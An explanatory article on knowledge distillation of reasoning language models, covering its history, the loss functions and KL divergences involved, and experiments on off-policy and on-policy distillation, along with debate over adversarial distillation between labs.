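# Distilling reasoning models, and how fast frontier training methods spread between labs

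## What it means to train one model on another

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. AI companies use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, and to carry skills over into their next models. Other developers use it to catch up, sometimes without permission, because learning from a finished model can be much quicker than working out how its makers built it. Much of the recent interest concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

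The American companies OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) build most frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. They keep their trained models on their own computers and sell access, chiefly through an API, a paid interface that takes a customer's prompt and returns the model's output. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, competes with them. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax, Xiaomi (MiMo) and ByteDance, whose AI division is called Seed. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Some American models are also open-weight, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Amazon's Ergo and the models of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores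 on 3 December and ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Ergo first among American open-weight models.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" 95 per cent and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

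Researchers in reinforcement learning have a word for a rule of this kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models after the first stage, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If π stands for the policy, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

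π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model's parameters, or weights, are the very long list of numbers that determine its policy. Two models with quite different weights can have nearly the same policy if they give similar probabilities to the same continuations. This makes distillation possible, because training can adjust the student's weights to imitate the teacher using only enough evidence of the teacher's behaviour, without access to the teacher's weights.

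### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position adjust its weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do anything else. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

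Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to more carefully chosen text. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses token by token. They usually leave the prompt out of the scoring, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. When asked for the capital of France, a fine-tuned model replies that it is Paris. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, mostly written by people. Lambert now considers about a million prompts a good number, and judges that at that scale stronger models write better responses than most human writers can. Training data that a model has written, rewritten or graded is called synthetic data. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it did not write.

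In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored well and lowers it for those that scored badly. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took the scores from a second model, which it had trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with an automatic check that the final number matches the known solution or that the code passes its tests. Both methods are on-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it wrote itself. Generating all those attempts takes a lot of computation. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources on techniques of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

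Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the stage that turns a chatbot into a reasoning model. A reasoning trace is the working that such a model writes before its answer. Suppose the model is asked how long a train was moving if it left at 9:40, arrived at 13:05 and stopped twice, for 15 minutes each time. The trace might read, "9:40 to 12:40 is three hours, and 25 minutes more makes 3:25. Take off 15 for the stop, 3:10. No, there were two stops, so take off another 15. 2:55. Check: 2:55 plus 0:30 is 3:25. Good." The model then answers, "2 hours 55 minutes". Real traces can go on for thousands of tokens, with many more such wrong turns and corrections.

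A reasoning model's trace is more useful than its answer for training a student model, because the trace spells out the procedure. Companies therefore tend to withhold it. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that firms with reasoning models typically obscure the full trace from users. Open-weight reasoning models, by contrast, show it to anyone who runs them.

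### What "distillation" has meant

Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI* traces the first demonstration of distillation to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that one small model could take over what a large ensemble (a set of models whose predictions are averaged) had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all at Google, credited this work when they introduced the name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their view, people's tendency to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values had held the idea back, because it makes it hard to see how the same knowledge could move into a model of a different shape. They proposed thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

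An image classifier gives some probability to every label, and even the probabilities of the wrong labels contain useful information. It might give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Ordinary training, which uses only the label "BMW", loses this information. Hinton and his co-authors trained the student to match all the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, after adjusting them mathematically so that the tiny values counted for more.

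Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", using the test images to set the size of the correction, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

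This is classical distillation, which requires the teacher's probabilities. The term soon broadened. A thesis from the same year, *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), used it for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. In 2016 Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush trained a student on whole sentences written by the teacher, as a practical approximation to matching the teacher's probabilities over every possible sentence. After ChatGPT appeared, developers did much the same with chatbots' answers, and distillation came to mean using a stronger model's outputs to train a weaker one.

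Classical distillation does not work through a commercial API, because the API does not expose the probabilities that the method needs, as Lambert points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 article in his newsletter, Interconnects. A company distilling its own model can use those probabilities, and even the model's internal activations, while competitors using the API get only text.

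A teacher model can write answers for the student to imitate, or it can judge answers the student has written. *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*, a Reuters report in Asia Financial from January 2025, described distillation as the second method and added that most academics had used the word differently. By then, researchers had already developed a more exact version of that method, called on-policy distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines it as training with a teacher's guidance on text the student generated. It often involves comparing the two models' probabilities, which makes it partly a return to classical distillation.

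By 2026 American companies were also using "distillation" as an accusation, complaining of "distillation attacks" by Chinese firms. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objected that distillation is an industry standard and that illicit use often involves separate misconduct, such as jailbreaking or disguising who is using the API. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "authorized" distillation, done inside a company or under a permissive licence, from "adversarial" distillation. The training can be the same in both, but they differ in permission and usually in how much of the teacher the developer can see.

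### Four things an outsider might obtain

A developer that distils a frontier model obtains something that belongs to a frontier lab, though it is not obvious what. Helen Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she divided a lab's intellectual property into trained models and the inputs used to make them: algorithms, data and hardware. Under algorithms she included algorithmic secrets, the unpublished designs, training recipes, research ideas and know-how that a lab uses, some of which would fit into a single sentence. She placed distillation mainly under data, as a way of generating training material, and told the senators that nobody can use it to steal an entire model.

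Someone outside a lab might obtain a model's weights, its outputs, the method used to produce it, or only the knowledge that such a model can be built. Any customer can buy the outputs, and anyone can learn that it can be built as soon as a lab demonstrates it.

The weights are the most valuable part of a model to obtain. For a leading model they fill a file of perhaps several terabytes, by Toner's estimate, and whoever holds the file has the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They can also generate as many outputs as their hardware allows. But the weights don't include the training method. Anyone could download DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in January 2025, yet researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, still had to start a project to build something like it. One of them, Lewis Tunstall, said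 in Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies* that the distillation process was the easiest thing to replicate. This implies that the reinforcement learning was harder, and the weights don't contain the problems or checks used for it.

A model's outputs give an outsider less than its weights or training recipe would. When the Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on about a million examples, many of them from stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The institute got a great deal of GPT-4o's writing this way, but not its weights or OpenAI's recipe. It had to devise the later training stages itself, including a small reinforcement learning run on some 10,000 prompts. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, recalls that open groups in those years struggled to reproduce, or even learn of, the closed labs' basic techniques, although anyone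 could buy the closed models' answers.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes the stages of training in order, but following them takes a lot of computing power. Lambert says Alibaba and Xiaomi followed a similar recipe for their own models, and both are large companies with large computing resources. DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI chip) to pretrain the base model, and another 147,000 for R1's reinforcement learning. A reader without chips can't produce the model from the paper alone. DeepSeek also released the weights, but a lab can publish its recipe without doing so.

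The slightest of the four can still change a company's direction. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The firm had been looking for something important to do and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, until ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it is plausible. Even with that direction, DeepSeek took until late 2024 to come close to the American models.

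Two developers can reach similar scores in very different ways. One might copy a finished model's outputs, while the other achieves a replication, carrying out the training method itself and reaching a comparable result. Benchmarks don't easily distinguish a copy from a replication. Neither does the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and another developer's matching it, since both can appear six months later. Distinguishing them requires knowing what a student does and doesn't learn from a teacher's text or grades, and whether labs outside the frontier can do what frontier labs do or only reproduce what those labs have already done.

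## Learning from a teacher's written reasoning

The most direct way to distil a reasoning model is to give this teacher many problems and train a student model on what it writes. This off-policy method needs only the teacher's text and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### From prompts to a trained student

A developer first chooses prompts, usually problems in mathematics, programming or science whose answers a computer can check. Some come from contests, textbooks and forums, and others are written by language models. The developer sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times, and saves each reasoning trace with its answer. The developer then checks the answers automatically, as in reinforcement learning, and discards the traces that led to wrong ones. The student is trained to predict both the remaining traces and their answers.

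Out of four attempts at the problem of the train that stopped twice, three might reach the correct answer of 2 hours 55 minutes by different methods, while the fourth leaves out a stop and gives 3 hours 10. The developer drops the fourth and trains the student on the other three. Because the developer checks only final answers, an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out would also pass.

### The loss, with and without the teacher's probabilities

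Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the student gives a low probability to what the teacher does. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. In classical distillation the developer knows p, and softens both sets of probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) ÷ Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here i is one possible next token and j runs over all of them. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the unlikely options count for more. The loss at one position in the text is

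classical loss = −T² × Σ_i p_i(T) × log q_i(T)

and the developer adds this up over all positions. The factor T² is there because softening would otherwise shrink the training updates.

An API customer sees only the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on that the teacher wrote in reply to a prompt x. The loss then depends on those tokens alone:

text loss = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + …] = −log q(y | x)

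This approximates the classical loss at a temperature of 1. To see why, average the text loss over everything the teacher might write, weighting each text by its probability:

average text loss = −Σ_y p(y | x) × log q(y | x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its writing is, and training the student cannot change it. The other term is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

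KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y | x) × log [p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x)]

The forward KL divergence measures how far the student's policy is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two match. Reducing the average text loss reduces this divergence. Minimizing the classical loss at a temperature of 1 also reduces it, position by position along the teacher's texts. "Forward" means that the average is taken over the teacher's writing, so the loss doesn't measure how the student performs after its own mistakes, which is one reason for on-policy training.

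Suppose the teacher has written "There were two stops, so" and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "take", 0.3 to "subtract" and 0.1 to "that" as the next token. The student currently assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can compute the exact loss, which is 1.40. Of this, 0.90 is entropy and 0.50 is the divergence that training can remove. An API customer sees only the token the teacher produces at each step. The table shows the loss for each token the customer might see, and how much training pushes the student's score for each option. The push is the target minus the student's current probability, where the target is 1 for the token seen and 0 for the others.

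| What the developer sees | How often | Loss | Push on "take" | Push on "subtract" | Push on "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "take" | 60% | 1.61 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| "subtract" | 30% | 1.20 | −0.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| "that" | 10% | 0.69 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Average of single samples | | 1.40 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| All three probabilities | | 1.40 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Each sample pushes the student in a somewhat wrong direction, but the errors cancel out over many samples, so the customer needs a lot of them. In ten draws there is a 35 per cent chance that "that" never appears, and the student would then learn that the teacher never uses it. Real customers rarely get even ten draws at the same point, because two traces soon diverge. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives one draw in each of 5,000 different contexts, and the student has to generalise across similar ones. It should therefore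 learn the teacher's common moves well and its rare ones poorly.

Two practical choices also change what the student imitates. Developers often sample the teacher at a temperature below 1, which favours its more likely tokens. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sampled their main teacher at 0.6 and allowed only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. With those settings, the "that" in the example would never appear, however many samples the customer bought. The other choice is to discard wrong answers. If the teacher solves a problem one time in four, the student trains only on the successful quarter of the attempts, so its target is the teacher's policy given success.

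One advantage of text over probabilities is that any model can be trained on another's text. Matching probabilities token by token is awkward when the two models divide words into tokens differently.

### DeepSeek's students

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained in this way. According to its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples generated using R1. It gave the smaller models no reinforcement learning, to show what distillation could do alone. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion.

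The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single try. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, many of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The table includes GPT-4o, a chatbot without reasoning training, for comparison.

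| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
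| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest student easily beats GPT-4o at contest mathematics but does much worse at science and programming. Traces seem to pass on a way of working through problems more readily than knowledge. The starting model also matters: the 70B Llama student does no better on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the same students to estimate how much pretraining can be replaced by distillation. The estimated saving is several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, and the essay cites the size of that gap as a reason not to rely on any one benchmark.

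The last row of the table comes from an experiment on whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. DeepSeek took the 32B Qwen base model and ran reinforcement learning on it for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model at the time, but it solved only 47.0 per cent of AIME problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled model.

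The difference makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and a small model rarely produces a long, sound argument. A teacher's traces give the student good arguments from the start. In DeepSeek's early trials with 7B and 16B models, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

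The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. Distillation is the cheaper option only for a developer who has a model like R1 to copy, and DeepSeek itself concluded that going beyond existing models may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well together. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) lists two models that other teams made by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled 7B student. These averaged 51.6 and 52.9 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for the student itself.

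### How much data, and from which teacher

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little data would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model answer each one with a reasoning trace. They then removed badly formatted questions and any that an ordinary 7B or 32B Qwen model could solve. They chose 1,000 of the rest, covering 50 subjects and weighted towards long traces. Fine-tuning a 32B Qwen chatbot on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven GPU hours.

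The chatbot had solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. The new model, s1, solved 15, and its teacher solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's score to 17 without further training. Whenever s1 was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake.

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student most likely learned the mathematics in pretraining and learned from the traces to work at length and check its results. This explanation also fits the finding that an automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 training answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly left the wrong ones in because they wanted the student to learn the process. The choice of questions mattered more. Picking 1,000 at random, or only by length or variety, gave results about 30 per cent worse on AIME, while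 training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

Yet s1 remained well behind DeepSeek's 32B student, which had 800 times as many examples and a different teacher. Guha and colleagues tested the effect of quantity, among other factors, in over 1,000 controlled experiments. In most, they changed one step of the recipe, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7B Qwen chatbot on them and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. With the best recipe found at each stage, scores rose steadily as they increased the data from 316 examples to 31,600. A student they then trained on 1.2 million examples solved 53.3 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 38.0 per cent for DeepSeek's student of the same size. A small set of examples can therefore get a model to reason, at least a 32B one, but larger sets keep improving it.

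Guha and colleagues also found that the quality of question sources mattered more than their variety. Programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for questions from sixteen sources. Asking the teacher each question 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions.

Discarding wrong answers is a standard step in the procedure, but it made no significant difference. In the mathematics experiments, keeping only the answers that a GPT model verified gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for keeping the same number at random. Like the half-wrong answers in s1, this suggests that a model can learn something useful from a failed attempt at a hard problem. A strict check may also remove the hardest questions, because the teacher gets those wrong most often.

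QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 outscores it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. Students that learned mathematics from QwQ-32B averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for students of R1 and 30.6 for students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as the student, which may have made its style easier to learn, but the experiments did not test this.

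Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, found a similar mismatch in web agents, models that operate websites by clicking and typing. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 53.8 per cent of the tasks on WebArena, a standard test of such agents, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 51.2 per cent. But Gemini 3 Pro was the better teacher. Its 8B student completed 36.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 27.0 per cent for a student of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model had also been less successful than Gemini 3 Pro on most of the practice websites that supplied the training data. A developer choosing a teacher probably learns more from a small trial on its own prompts than from a leaderboard.

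### Whether the working or the answer carries the lesson

The simplest way to find out what a trace contributes is to remove it. Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B Llama model on the outputs of the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
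|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini's traces | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude's traces | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT's traces | 54.8 | 14.8 |

On the school problems, nearly all of the gain came from the teacher's traces. A 3B model can't do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down. Training on traces teaches it to write the steps and use them, while training only on answers teaches it to state the result at once. On the harder problems, training on traces scored between 1 and 5 points higher than training on answers alone, so the traces helped much less when the student was too weak to follow them.

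Companies usually show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. The student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but still a useful amount. Allouah and colleagues elsewhere describe the whole experiment as using summaries of frontier models' reasoning, so even the "traces" in the table may be condensed. If so, a student could learn more from the hidden originals than the figures show.

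Lù and Reddy ran the same kind of test on web agents, for which the "answer" is a sequence of clicks and keystrokes. They had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 invented tasks on six practice websites, writing a short piece of reasoning before each action. They then used the same model to judge the attempts and kept the 2,322 it rated successful. Fine-tuning on these raised a 9B Qwen model's success rate on WebArena's 381 test tasks from 31.0 to 41.5 per cent. Without the reasoning in the training data, the Qwen model reached only 33.6 per cent, so three-quarters of the improvement came from the reasoning.

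Cutting the reasoning short was worse still. With each passage cut off at 500 characters, about half the average length, the student scored 31.0, no better than before training. At 250 characters it scored 26.8. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student was learning to break off in the middle of a thought. A summary, unlike a cut-off trace, would still make sense. The gap between 31.0 and the 33.6 scored without reasoning is only about ten tasks, too few to show that a half-length trace is worse than none, but the score at 250 characters is clearly lower.

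On web tasks, unlike in mathematics, discarding failed attempts helped. Without the judge's filter, the student had more attempts to learn from but scored 37.0 instead of 41.5. This may be because a failed attempt at a web task can consist largely of wrong clicks, while a failed proof can be sound until its last line.

How much answers matter depends on where one tests the student, although these experiments might suggest that they hardly matter. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Qwen model on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several passages. They tested it on new MuSiQue questions and on three reading tests that it had not trained for. One version learned only the correct answers, and another learned from the student's own traces that had led to correct answers.

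For a third version, Li and colleagues used their own method, REDIST, which adapts traces to the student. The student drafts an attempt, and another model checks the draft against the passages and edits it, repairing it if the answer was wrong. An untrained copy of the student then reads the draft and the edited versions, and they keep whichever makes that copy most confident of the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

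| Trained on | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's own traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Traces edited by REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

On MuSiQue, the test it had trained for, the student did much better when trained on answers alone than on its own unedited traces. But answer-only training left it no better than before on the other tests, and its QuALITY score fell by 10 points. Training on good reasoning traces taught it something it could use on other tests too. A developer who tested the student only on MuSiQue would have seen little difference between training on answers, which scored 56.2, and training on REDIST's traces, which scored 58.4.

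REDIST's lead does not come from the traces alone, because the method also changes the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning every token counts equally, so after a trace of 500 tokens, an answer of 5 tokens makes up about 1 per cent of the loss. Li and colleagues use

loss = (1 − α) × average over trace and answer + α × average over the answer alone

with α set to 0.15, which raises the answer's share in that example to about 16 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from this correction, which any developer could apply to unedited traces.

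*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) held the teacher's answers fixed and changed only the reasoning traces. Wang, an independent researcher, trained a 9B Qwen base model on 5,000 examples from programming sessions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. For a second student, Wang replaced Claude's reasoning with traces in the style of the Qwen family. Another Qwen model wrote these traces, after Wang trained it to reconstruct the reasoning of Qwen3.8-Max, the family's strongest model, from that model's prompts and answers. A critic model trained to tell real traces from invented ones helped make the imitations convincing.

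The student with the rewritten traces did better, scoring 68.3 against 64.6 on the programming test HumanEval+ and 59.5 against 52.4 on another, MBPP+. Wang suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn. The evidence for this is thin, since Wang trained each student only once, and the student with Claude's own traces fell from 66.5 to 33.5 on HumanEval+ during training before recovering to 64.6. The 3.7-point lead on that test means little beside swings that large. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing, because it held all five times Wang measured it. A simpler explanation is that the Claude traces may have been condensed, since Wang says the strongest models now return only an answer or a short summary of their reasoning.

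Other comparisons in the same paper show much larger effects. Wang trained two students on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one with traces in the Qwen style and the other with traces from an earlier reconstruction method. The first scored 59.2 on HumanEval+ and the second scored 3.7. The second student increasingly fell into loops and repetition, so poor traces can prevent a student from learning from good answers.

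The source of the answers mattered too. A student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own traces and answers scored only 47.0 on HumanEval+ and 24.6 on MBPP+, even though the traces were in the family's style. This is evidence against the idea that a teacher is good because its style is familiar. Much of what a student learns about programming may come from the answers, because they are long pieces of working code. Wang did not train a student on the answers alone, so it is unclear how much even the best of these traces added.

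## Grading the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from finished traces is trained to predict each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself, including its mistakes.

The problem grows with length. If a student has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, it will get through 100 steps without one about 37 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about 0.004 per cent of the time (0.99^1000). A student can recover from a mistake, and reasoning traces contain plenty of corrections, but these correct the teacher's mistakes. When the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, its training data may never show how to recover, and its next steps start from an even less familiar position, which researchers call compounding error.

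People who train robots by imitation already had a remedy. They let the learner act, ask an expert what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and train it on the expert's answers. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*.

### Reverse KL

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt at a problem, and the developer runs the teacher over the text in a single pass to get the probability it would have assigned to each token at each position. This takes much less compute than having the teacher generate a trace. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.

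The usual measure of the distance between them is the reverse KL divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, as before, its value at one position is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i × log(q_i ÷ p_i)

and the developer averages this over the student's text. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives them 0.5 and 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

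reverse KL = 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

forward KL = 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The reverse figure is higher because the student puts half its probability on a token that the teacher seldom uses. In a more extreme case, where the teacher divides its probability evenly between two good methods and the student uses only one of them, the reverse KL is 0.69 and the forward KL is infinite. If the teacher instead uses only one method and the student divides its probability evenly between that method and a bad one, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is 0.69.

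Reverse KL therefore produces a student that keeps to things the teacher would probably write, even if it drops some of the teacher's options, a behavior called mode-seeking. This suits a small student, which can't reproduce everything a large teacher does. Forward KL pushes such a student to cover all the teacher's options, so the student can end up giving probability to tokens that the teacher would avoid. Agarwal and colleagues connect this with hallucination. However, reverse KL makes the student's writing less varied, and they found that the best choice depended on the task.

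The direction of the KL is a separate choice from who writes the text. In their main comparison, Agarwal and colleagues trained students on text the students had written, but used forward KL at each position for summaries and arithmetic.

### A score for every token

Developers often run on-policy distillation on their existing reinforcement learning software. They give each token y_t that the student writes a reward of

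log p(y_t) − log q(y_t)

In the two-token example, the token to which the teacher gives probability 0.9 gets a reward of log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or +0.59, and the other token gets −1.61. The student writes each token half the time, so the average reward is −0.51. This is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed, so raising the average reward lowers the divergence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives one score to a whole attempt. If a student forgets the train's second stop and answers 3 hours 10 minutes, the attempt fails, and training makes all its tokens less likely, including the correct steps before the mistake. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt has 50 tokens or 50,000. A teacher's scores for the same attempt can show where it went wrong.

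*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a service for fine-tuning open models, gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but a 4B Qwen student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a 235B Qwen model, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but the wrong final answer drew no penalty because it followed naturally from what the student had already written. The scores measure agreement with the teacher and don't directly measure whether an answer is correct. A student trained this way also inherits the teacher's mistakes.

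### From short summaries to reasoning models

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced generalised knowledge distillation, which lets a developer choose the divergence and the share of training text that comes from the student. They used a teacher with 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million, all from Google's T5 family. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy training produced 2.1 times the improvement of the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school arithmetic. The students had already been fine-tuned with supervision, because a teacher can't usefully score incoherent text. These tasks need only short outputs, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning over thousands of tokens.

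Alibaba used the method on reasoning models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the company trained its six smaller Qwen3 models first on its larger models' written answers (the off-policy phase) and then by on-policy distillation. To compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, it took an 8B student that had finished the off-policy phase and trained it further with each method on mathematics and programming problems. The table gives the percentages of problems solved.

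| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored highest on every test and used a tenth of the computation, although the GPU hours don't include the reinforcement learning used to train the teachers. The first row is only a starting point, so the table doesn't show how much the student would have improved with more off-policy training.

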